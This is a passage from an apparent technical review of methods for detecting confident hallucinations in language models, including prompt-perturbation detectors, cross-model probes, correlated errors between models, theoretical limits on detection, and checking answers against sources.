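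If so, the model already knows enough to answer correctly, and deleting "Warner Bros. Records" alone might bring out the right answer. This test removes part of the question to find a cue that has too much influence, whereas the test in the previous section removed supplied evidence that the answer should depend on.

### How a cue retrieves the wrong answer

The paper uses the word "key" for whatever leads the model to one stored association rather than another. In the simplest case, a right key competes with a wrong one:

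P(right answer) = P(right key) × P(right answer | right key) + P(wrong key) × P(right answer | wrong key)

Suppose the wrong key has a probability of 0.8, and the model answers correctly 98 per cent of the time with the right key and 2 per cent of the time with the wrong one. Its overall accuracy is then 21 per cent. If deleting a cue lowers the wrong key's probability to 0.3, accuracy rises to 69 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new.

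Two further assumptions connect the keys to training: the rest of the prompt favours neither key, and a question evokes a key in proportion to how often the two occurred together in the training text. Under these assumptions, a wrong key can have more influence than the right one because it is common in general or because the question's wording is closely tied to it. The researchers could not check this against the original training text, but when they used extra training to teach models associations between invented people and institutions, the more frequent association gained influence in all three models tested.

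They studied real associations with ScientistQA, a set of questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists. They neutralised one phrase at a time, such as the name of an award, by replacing its embeddings with the model's average embedding. They then measured the change in the difference between the two names' average log-probability per token. Neutralising a phrase changed this difference by 0.45 on average when the model's answer was wrong and by 0.50 when it was right, while neutralising unrelated phrases of the same length changed it by 0.04 or less. Right answers depended on single phrases as much as wrong ones did, so a check that counted any large change as a sign of error would fail here.

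The direction of the change is more informative. In each of 91 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, the researchers found one phrase that favoured the wrong scientist and another that favoured the right one. They neutralised each in turn and drew ten answers at temperature 0.8.

| Phrase neutralised | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong name | 52.4% | 44.7% |
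| The one favouring the right name | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Neutralising an unrelated phrase instead of the misleading one left the share of right answers at 38.0 per cent, so the recovery depended on choosing the right phrase. Neutralising both phrases made the model less accurate than leaving the question unchanged.

Many of these errors were unstable, since the model named the right scientist in more than a third of samples before any intervention. Resampling would have produced disagreement on many of the questions. That disagreement would help a detector only if right answers varied less than wrong ones, and semantic entropy performed close to chance on ScientistQA as a whole.

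### Two rounds of removal

The detector needs the model's answer and one alternative. It divides the prompt into two-word spans, neutralises each in turn and records how much the margin between the two answers changes. It then deletes the most influential span and repeats the procedure on the remaining text.

The second round is meant to separate two cases that look alike in the first. If a misleading cue produced the answer, deleting it should make the model switch to the other answer and depend strongly on the cue that supports it. If the cue was sound, deleting it should leave the model undecided.

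The paper illustrates this with a question whose right answer is Stephen Hawking. The model favors Peter Higgs by a margin of 0.67, which means the tokens of Higgs's name are on average about twice as probable as those of Hawking's. Removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" lowers the margin by 1.00 to −0.33, so the model then favors Hawking. In a second question, the model correctly favors Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63. Removing the most influential phrase, "and the Canada Gairdner" (a medical award), cuts his lead to 0.01, practically a tie.

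Two chosen examples can't show how often this pattern occurs. The detector is a logistic regression trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so it does not apply the pattern as a fixed rule. Its 127 inputs include the changes in score from both rounds, the shifts in the model's hidden states, and the hidden states before any perturbation.

### Scores on known and unknown facts

The researchers tested which facts a model knew by asking it separate yes-or-no questions about the two scientists. The "known" column below covers only questions whose facts the model got right in this test. TriviaQA questions come with retrieved passages here, and DROP is a reading comprehension test that often requires arithmetic. All AUROCs are for Llama-3.1-8B.

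| Detector | ScientistQA, known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.747 |
| Probe on the chosen answer | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.503 |

Removing words works much better on ScientistQA when the model has learned the facts, as the account predicts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method scored between 0.74 and 0.76 for all three models tested. A mistake in a long calculation may not come from any single phrase in the question, so deleting two words at a time would then be less likely to expose it.

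A detector trained only on ScientistQA scored 0.931 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The new questions kept ScientistQA's two-candidate format and covered only cases where the model had learned the facts about both candidates. Transfer to a different format was harder, and the Llama detector trained on TriviaQA scored 0.709 on DROP.

Removing words accounts for only part of the high scores. With Llama on the known questions, a classifier that used only undisturbed hidden states, including those for both candidate answers, scored 0.894. Adding the shifts caused by perturbation raised this to 0.910. The gain was similar for Mistral-7B (0.807 to 0.825) and larger for Qwen2.5-7B (0.762 to 0.853). In the new domains, the gain was larger for all three models, at 0.04 for Llama, 0.14 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen. I think this is good evidence that perturbation helps a detector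 generalize to new subjects, but weaker evidence that it is needed on familiar ones.

It also matters which words are removed. Training and testing the Llama detector with random spans instead of the most influential ones lowered its score in the new domains from 0.933 to 0.883. Leaving out the second round lowered the score on known ScientistQA questions from 0.910 to 0.886.

### The paired alternative and the cost

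On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, one of the two candidate answers is always right. The detector therefore only has to choose between them, which is easier than judging a single answer to an open question. For GSM8K and DROP, another language model wrote the alternative answer, with no guarantee that it was right.

A second version of the detector measures only how much less likely the model's own answer becomes as words are removed from the question, so it can't identify which rival answer becomes more likely. The table compares the two versions on known ScientistQA questions and on two of the other datasets. The Llama figures come from a slightly different set of questions from those above.

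| Model | ScientistQA, with and without alternative | TriviaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.902 → 0.866 | 0.965 → 0.896 | 0.919 → 0.873 |
| Mistral | 0.822 → 0.736 | 0.964 → 0.943 | 0.968 → 0.956 |
| Qwen | 0.861 → 0.758 | 0.909 → 0.885 | 0.907 → 0.728 |

The alternative clearly helps, but most of the signal remains without it. On GSM8K, the simpler version did slightly better for Llama and Mistral, possibly because comparing two long solutions adds noise.

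Testing every span meant running about 74 perturbed versions of the prompt per question, which took 2.65 seconds on one A100 GPU with an eight-billion-parameter model. Using the model's attention to choose which spans to test cut the time to 1.68 seconds and lowered Llama's AUROC by less than 0.01 on each dataset. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to the model's probabilities and hidden states, so it can't be used with a model that returns only text.

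### How a harmless preamble can produce a confident error

A model can answer a question correctly, then get it wrong when words are added before it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call this result CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They counted an answer as known if the model gave it exactly in one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They then put several sentences before the same question. In one version, the user is working on a big school project, finds some of the material hard and asks for help with "the tricky parts". In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

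Neither preamble is relevant to the answer, but with one added, the models got some questions wrong even though they knew the answers. With the school-project preamble, Mistral-7B got 691 TriviaQA questions wrong and 18,916 right, an error rate of 3.5 per cent on questions it had just answered correctly six times. Across six models, two datasets and both preambles, the error rate ranged from about 2 to 20 per cent after the researchers discarded doubtful cases.

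To find confident errors, they measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors fell on the confident side. For Mistral with the school project, the share was about 20 per cent by token probability, which amounts to fewer than one in a hundred known questions. The instruction-tuned Mistral was worse. About a fifth of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher, while the same share of the base model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher.

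Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the same questions produced confident errors under both preambles. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28 per cent of the questions with a confident error under either preamble had one under both, compared with 5 per cent for random selections of errors. They conclude that these errors are not noise.

However, faulty marking could produce the same overlap, and some of the examples are doubtful. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, a model switched from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake. Another model, asked for the measure of how many species live in an area, switched from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is more precise. Other examples are real errors. Asked for the publisher of a Harry Potter book, one model answered Scholastic when given the plain question, but then switched to J.K. Rowling with a probability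 of 0.99. That looks like a strong association displacing a known fact, although nobody traced it to the training text.

Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed a substantial share of the errors. Counting distinct answers among samples did worst, and token probability and predictive entropy did better. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also withhold more right answers. In the published version, Simhi and colleagues report that existing methods did worse on confident errors than on hallucinations in general. This is partly because the confident errors were selected for certainty, so a filter based on certainty will tend to miss them.

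The follow-up, *HACK*, used steering to test whether the model really had the knowledge. Steering changes a model's activations as it runs to push it towards factual answers. It reduced errors by up to 22 per cent on known facts, but by less than 8 per cent on unknown ones. The difference supports the researchers' test for knowledge, since steering should help mainly when the model has a right answer to recover.

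### Choosing the perturbation

Whether a tester notices one of these errors depends on what they change. With the preamble in place, the model may give the same wrong answer in all ten samples. Paraphrasing only the question keeps the preamble, just as paraphrasing kept the misleading surname in the experiment with invented people. Removing the preamble restores the right answer, because the researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly without it. The two-stage method might not find the cause, since it removes only two words at a time and the preamble is several sentences long.

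The same comparison can also mislead. If a tester starts with the plain question and adds the preamble, the right answer becomes wrong, and a rule that treats change as a sign of error will flag the right answer. The change proves that the model is wrong under at least one of the prompts, but not which one. The flip in the Hawking example didn't establish which name was right either, so the classifier had to learn from labelled cases what such a flip usually means.

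### When a likelier output displaces the correct one

Strong priors can also interfere with tasks that need no factual knowledge. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B a simple cipher in which each letter stands for the one before it in the alphabet. For "jogjefm", the model correctly wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then answered "infield", which is a more common word than the correct answer, "infidel".

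They also asked the model to count a row of identical letters and to form a word from the initials of other words. It counted well when the answer was a multiple of ten but scored 0 per cent at most other lengths, and most numbers never appeared among its answers.

Adding the sentence "do not rely on your prior knowledge" helped with two of the three tasks, although it gave no information about the answer. Lightly fine-tuning a single layer helped with all three. The fine-tuned models had never seen the test answers in training, so they could not have memorised them.

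| Version | Counting | Cipher | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A tester could use the added sentence as a perturbation check and flag any answer it changes. The gains in accuracy imply that this would catch at least 43 per cent of the errors in counting, 38 per cent of those with initials and 4 per cent of those in the cipher. Zhang and colleagues did not test the sentence in this way, so the number of right answers it would flag is unknown.

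They conclude that the model already had the information and that its prior led it away from the answer. The cipher example supports this directly. The fine-tuning results are less clear, because training on thousands of examples over 50 passes could also have taught the model to do the task. To test this, they fine-tuned it on multiplying three-digit numbers and on writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is common enough to be a strong default. Accuracy on these tasks also rose, but much less, so fine-tuning seems to both teach some skill and weaken the prior.

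Other ways of reaching the hidden information failed or gave mixed results. Probes trained to read the answer from the hidden states fell to 0 per cent on answers they had not seen in training. Steering the model to favour the prompt over its prior gave 9.5 per cent on counting and 3.9 per cent on initials, both below the original model's scores. Removing the direction in the activations that reflects how common each token is raised counting to 19.8 per cent but lowered initials to 6.7 per cent. One intervention can therefore recover knowledge hidden by a prior when another can't, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

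### When there is no right answer to recover

In all these cases, the model could produce the right answer once something stopped suppressing it. The two-key formula shows what happens when the model can't do this. The table uses the earlier numbers and changes only how often the right key leads to the right answer.

| What the model has learned | Right answer given the right key | Right answer before removal | After removal |
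|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | 98% | 21% | 69% |
| Nothing definite | 50% | 12% | 36% |
| A falsehood | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the model has learned nothing definite, removing the cue weakens the wrong answer without producing the right one. This can look the same as a right answer weakening because the words that supported it were removed. If the model has learned a falsehood, the cue and the rest of the question both lead to the same wrong answer, so removing the cue changes nothing.

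The drop from 0.910 to 0.794 on ScientistQA fits the middle row, because the full set has many more errors about facts the model had not learned. It hardly tests the last row, because the model clearly favoured the wrong fact in only 5 per cent of the full set's errors.

The detector scored 0.949 on TriviaQA even though, in a closed-book test, the model clearly preferred the wrong answer on 48 per cent of the questions it had got wrong and had no clear preference on another 37 per cent. This is weak evidence that removing words exposes learned falsehoods, because the retrieved passages could supply facts that the model lacked, and the detector also saw both candidate answers and the undisturbed hidden states. The shifts in hidden states caused by perturbation scored only 0.755 by themselves.

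The condition may hold for a large minority of errors. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' hallucinations, the right answer already had a substantial probability when the model committed to a wrong one, and the share rose with model size. Resampling would also expose many of these errors, because an answer with a probability of 0.2 has an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten samples. Removing words can add more when the model has learned the right answer but a cue in the question has pushed that answer's probability close to zero. If the wrong answer stays the same whichever words are removed, the tester can't use this method to distinguish it from a well-supported correct answer.

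## What can find the errors that perturbation misses?

If a model gives the same wrong answer under every perturbation, a detector needs information from another source. A second language model may supply it, since it may not have learned the falsehood that the first model learned firmly. Tan and colleagues built a detector on this idea after finding that even probes did worse on errors that a model repeats.

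### Adding a second model

In their cross-model probe, the first model answers the question as usual. A second model then processes the question and that answer in a single pass, without writing anything itself. A small network, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns the second model's activations at one token into an error score, s₂. An ordinary probe on the first model gives a score s₁, and the detector combines the two:

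score = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Tan and colleagues choose the value that works best on validation data. The table gives the AUROC on repeated errors without and with the second model. The last two columns use probes trained on the other dataset.

| First model | SciQ | TriviaQA | SciQ, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA, trained on SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 → 0.866 | 0.792 → 0.847 | 0.729 → 0.829 | 0.740 → 0.802 |
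| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.825 → 0.840 | 0.863 → 0.909 | 0.749 → 0.821 | 0.773 → 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.747 → 0.812 | 0.851 → 0.933 | 0.743 → 0.793 | 0.787 → 0.875 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.773 → 0.855 | 0.816 → 0.850 | 0.777 → 0.846 | 0.693 → 0.787 |

The second model could help because it has more knowledge or because it makes different mistakes. Tests on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated SciQ errors suggest that both matter. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, scored 0.813 alone, below Qwen's 0.825, but the combination scored 0.845. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and only 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the detector used only the second model's score. The method then amounts to having a stronger model assess the answer, which developers can't do if their strongest model is the one under test.

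The figures for Qwen2.5-14B may be biased, because Llama-3.1-70B was both its second model and the grader of its answers. The bias is probably small, since the grader could see the reference answers.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses no labeled answers and instead measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. On closed-book TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.75, slightly below the 0.78 for entropy.

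When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the measure fell to 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to the second model sharing the first one's gaps. They did not test repeated errors separately.

### How often models share a wrong answer

A second model seems least likely to help with common misconceptions. In one case from Ganesh and colleagues, a model names Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. The reference answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier. Any model trained on similar text will have far more mentions of Parks than of Colvin in its training data.

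Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But the rest include every question that Llama answered correctly, as well as any on which it gave Qwen's answer in most samples but not all.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

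These results are compatible with Tan's because the two measure overlap differently. If Llama answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and shares Qwen's error on half of the other 20, the overlap is 10 per cent of all the questions but 50 per cent of those Llama got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A second model may therefore become less useful as a check as models improve, though each pair will also have fewer errors to share.

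Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the overlap between models' errors, because question writers supply tempting wrong options. Models may also share a preference for certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) accounted for position when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same option 50 to 71 per cent of the time, against an expected 27 to 38 per cent. Each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions, and the excess was not significant for the largest Claude model.

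Faulty test questions also produce agreement among models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on seven of those at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

Models share errors in free text too. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in code written in the programming language Rust, 55 per cent of hallucinated modules (units of code that a program can import) were produced by more than one model, compared with 25 per cent for other kinds of hallucination. In *HalluScore* (2026), the questions on which two DeepSeek models hallucinated overlapped by 65.8 per cent, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was below 35 per cent. These overlaps count questions on which both models hallucinated, even if their answers differed. When the answers do differ,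 comparing them can still flag a possible error.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out, however, that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on questions that all of them get wrong. Such questions were almost absent from multiple-choice tests, where a model can guess correctly by luck, but they did occur in open-ended mathematics and code.

### Why a different model may not be an independent one

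A cross-model probe uses activations, so it might escape errors that two models share in their answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by having 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, both through their answers and through probes on their activations. They call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

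false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation ρ is 0.3, both models accept the same false claim 8.8 per cent of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.2 reduces this overlap to 7.2 per cent. Lowering both error rates to 15 per cent, with ρ still at 0.3, reduces it to 6.1 per cent.

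In the experiments, probes lowered false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent of false claims, after an adjustment that made answers and probes accept the same number of claims. Nearly all of the gain came from accuracy, as the first term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent and the second only from 4.0 to 3.7. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

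They also found a way to sometimes prove that two models share an error without knowing the truth. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, this check can't distinguish their answers from those of two models that are right. Song's theorem describes the same weakness for a single model's related answers, and adding another model that makes the same mistake does not remove it.

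### What labelled errors add

A cross-model probe also needs examples that somebody has marked wrong. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, detection is usually impossible without such examples and always possible with them.

The setup starts with a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. One world, K, is the real one, and G is the set of all statements that the language model produces. The detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, possibly with repeats, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether a statement belongs to any given world on the list, or to G. After each new statement, it outputs a guess about whether the model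 hallucinates, meaning that G contains a statement outside K. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when some procedure can identify the real world from the same true statements. Earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that this identification is impossible for most collections of worlds. A procedure that sees only true statements can rule out a world only if one of those statements is false in it, so it cannot rule out a world that contains all the true statements and some falsehoods as well.

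To see how this defeats a detector, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only the first n statements are true, and in one further world they all are. The model produces every statement, and the detector is shown the true ones in order. At some point the detector must guess that the model is sound, or it would be wrong forever in the world where everything is true. Suppose it does so after statement 50. If only statements 1 to 50 appear from then on, the real world is world 50, the model hallucinates, and the detector must eventually change its guess. The list can then continue with statement 51, and the same thing can happen again. If this repeats forever, every statement is true, but the detector never settles on the right answer.

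The paper gives the example of a collection in which world i contains the multiples of i, and wrongly concludes that no detector exists for this collection. The number i must eventually appear, and from then on the smallest number seen identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.

Adding labels changes the result, making detection possible for every list of worlds in the theorem's setting. Suppose the detector receives every possible statement over time, each correctly labelled true or false, and raises an alarm if the model produces any statement labelled false. Any falsehood the model produces will eventually appear with its label and trigger the alarm, while a model that produces no falsehoods will never trigger it.

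The guarantee relies on labels that eventually cover every statement, whereas a practical detector has a few thousand labelled answers and must judge ones that nobody has labelled. The theorem doesn't give the number of labels needed for that, and it leaves out prompts and labelling mistakes. It also concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, which is hardly in doubt for any current chatbot, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. A detector that is usually right therefore remains possible despite the negative result, but the positive result doesn't show that a probe trained on labelled errors will work.

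### Whether probes detect falsehood or wording

A probe that scores well may have learned something other than truth, such as the style of a benchmark's wrong answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contains prewritten answers instead of the model producing its own. As a control, they measured how similar the wording of the wrong answers was to that of the reference answers, which requires no language model.

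The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA probes a single layer, and DRIFT, the paper's own probe, uses differences between layers. The first four datasets supply the answers.

| Dataset | Wording control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
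| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench (several subjects) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The control uses the reference answer, which a real detector would not normally have, so a high control score does not prove that a probe relied on wording. SAPLMA, for example, scored close to chance on HaluEval even though the wording gave the answers away. There is better evidence that DRIFT relied on wording, because its score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. But a model's own mistakes could also be harder to recognise than ones written for a benchmark, which may explain some of the drop.

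How much signal remains after these controls varies by dataset. On HaluBench, both probes averaged 0.88 across twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this result as free of wording effects and in one place give the wording control as about 0.50, but their table lists 0.77, so wording may account for part of the result. On RAGTruth, both probes were at chance. They state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their table includes one at 0.78 and one at 0.39.

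The method at 0.78 measures how much the model's activations vary over ten sampled completions, so it is a perturbation check. It also scored 0.82 on HaluBench, but only 0.27 on TruthfulQA, because the activations varied less for myths than for truths. Reversing the score would give 0.73. The paper says the method includes a trained classifier, which should have learned whether high or low variation indicates an error, so the 0.27 is hard to interpret. If the result holds, a check that treats variation as a warning sign would have rated misconceptions as more reliable than correct answers.

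On TruthfulQA, the probes beat the wording control by only 0.04 to 0.06. This small margin is a reason to be cautious about the higher probe scores Cho and colleagues reported on the same benchmark, since they also wrote the answers into the prompt.

Probes also transfer poorly between datasets. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. The cross-model probe kept much more of its performance when Tan and colleagues moved it between SciQ and TriviaQA, but both datasets consist of short factual questions.

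### Checking answers against a source

An outside source can expose an error that all the model's answers share. The American Academy's list of members, an anchor in Song's terms, would settle the question about Sarita Adve even if the model named the ACM every time.

Such a check can establish that the evidence supports an answer, but not that the answer is true. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that in the worst case no signal inside a model can certify that an answer is true. Given a fixed body of evidence, however, a program can under certain conditions verify that an answer does not go beyond what the evidence implies. An answer that passes can still be false, and the check may reject a true answer because the evidence does not support it.

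Results on RAGTruth show how much checking against a source can help. The two probes in *PARALLAX* scored 0.46 and 0.47 there, while the two methods in Bouke's 2026 tests that compared each sentence with the supplied passages scored 0.83 and 0.85. The tests were not matched, and RAGTruth labels statements by whether the passages support them, which is exactly what those two methods assess. The same methods did much worse on RAGBench, so the comparison can be hard even when the source is available.

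Sometimes the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts an answer. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking, distinguishes statements that contradict the source from statements that no supplied evidence can verify. Evidence is likely to be missing more often for obscure people, about whom models may guess from a general association. Treating all unverifiable answers as errors would flag many true ones, but ignoring them would let many of these guesses through.

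An error in a source can lead the check to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. In the earlier example, 940 answers remain after a perfect resampling check, and 40 of them are wrong. Suppose a reference work covers 80 per cent of the questions and, through its own errors, contradicts 5 per cent of the right answers it covers. If it never repeats the model's errors, discarding the answers it contradicts removes 32 wrong ones and 36 right ones, leaving 872, of which 8 (0.9 per cent) are wrong. If it repeats half of the model's errors that it covers, 888 answers remain and 24 (2.7 per cent) are wrong. Such repetition is a real danger with web pages, because the model may have learned its misconception from the same pages or from copies of them.

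The last difficulty is that a language model often makes the comparison, and it has learned priors of its own. In the CounterCount tests, models often gave the usual number of parts when the image showed a different number. A model that compares an answer with a document could also favor its prior over the document, especially if it shares the misconception it is supposed to catch. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Models less accurate than the judge received inflated scores because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A simple program can make the comparison without this bias when the source gives a date or number in a fixed format, but few documents do.
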